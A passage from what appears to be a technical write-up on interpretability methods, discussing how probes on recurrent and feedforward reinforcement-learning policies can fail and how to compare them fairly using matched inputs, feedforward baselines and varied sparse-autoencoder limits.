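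If the averages at step 110 were instead 4.2 without the glass and 2.2 with it, changing the threshold would not fix the monitor unless the direction were also reversed. The cross-time tests described earlier can reveal both kinds of failure before anyone relies on a probe.

### Comparing recurrent and feedforward policies

A probe on a feedforward policy can stop working only if later inputs differ from those it was fitted on, but a probe on a recurrent policy can fail even on the same inputs, because the policy's activations also depend on earlier inputs. A comparison of the two should therefore give both networks the same recorded observations, as in the matched-input test. Otherwise, a difference between the probes may reflect the different routes the policies took.

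A policy's activations can change slowly even if it has no memory. Consecutive video frames look alike, so a feedforward network's activations will also be similar from one step to the next. The projection measure that Lubana and colleagues used could give a high figure for such a network, and an ordinary SAE's assumption that activations are independent over time would be just as inaccurate for it. A more useful measure of memory is the difference between the policy's figure and a feedforward network's on the same recordings, with the raw frames as a further control.

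Using the same sparsity limit for both policies can also make the comparison unfair. Suppose both policies need 15 features to describe the current frame and the recurrent one needs another 10 for its history. An SAE limited to 20 active features could fully describe the feedforward policy's activations but would have to omit some of the recurrent policy's. The recurrent policy might then look harder to interpret, or seem to represent the frame less accurately, only because its activations contain more information. Repeating the comparison with limits of 20, 30 and 40 would show whether the limit causes the difference.
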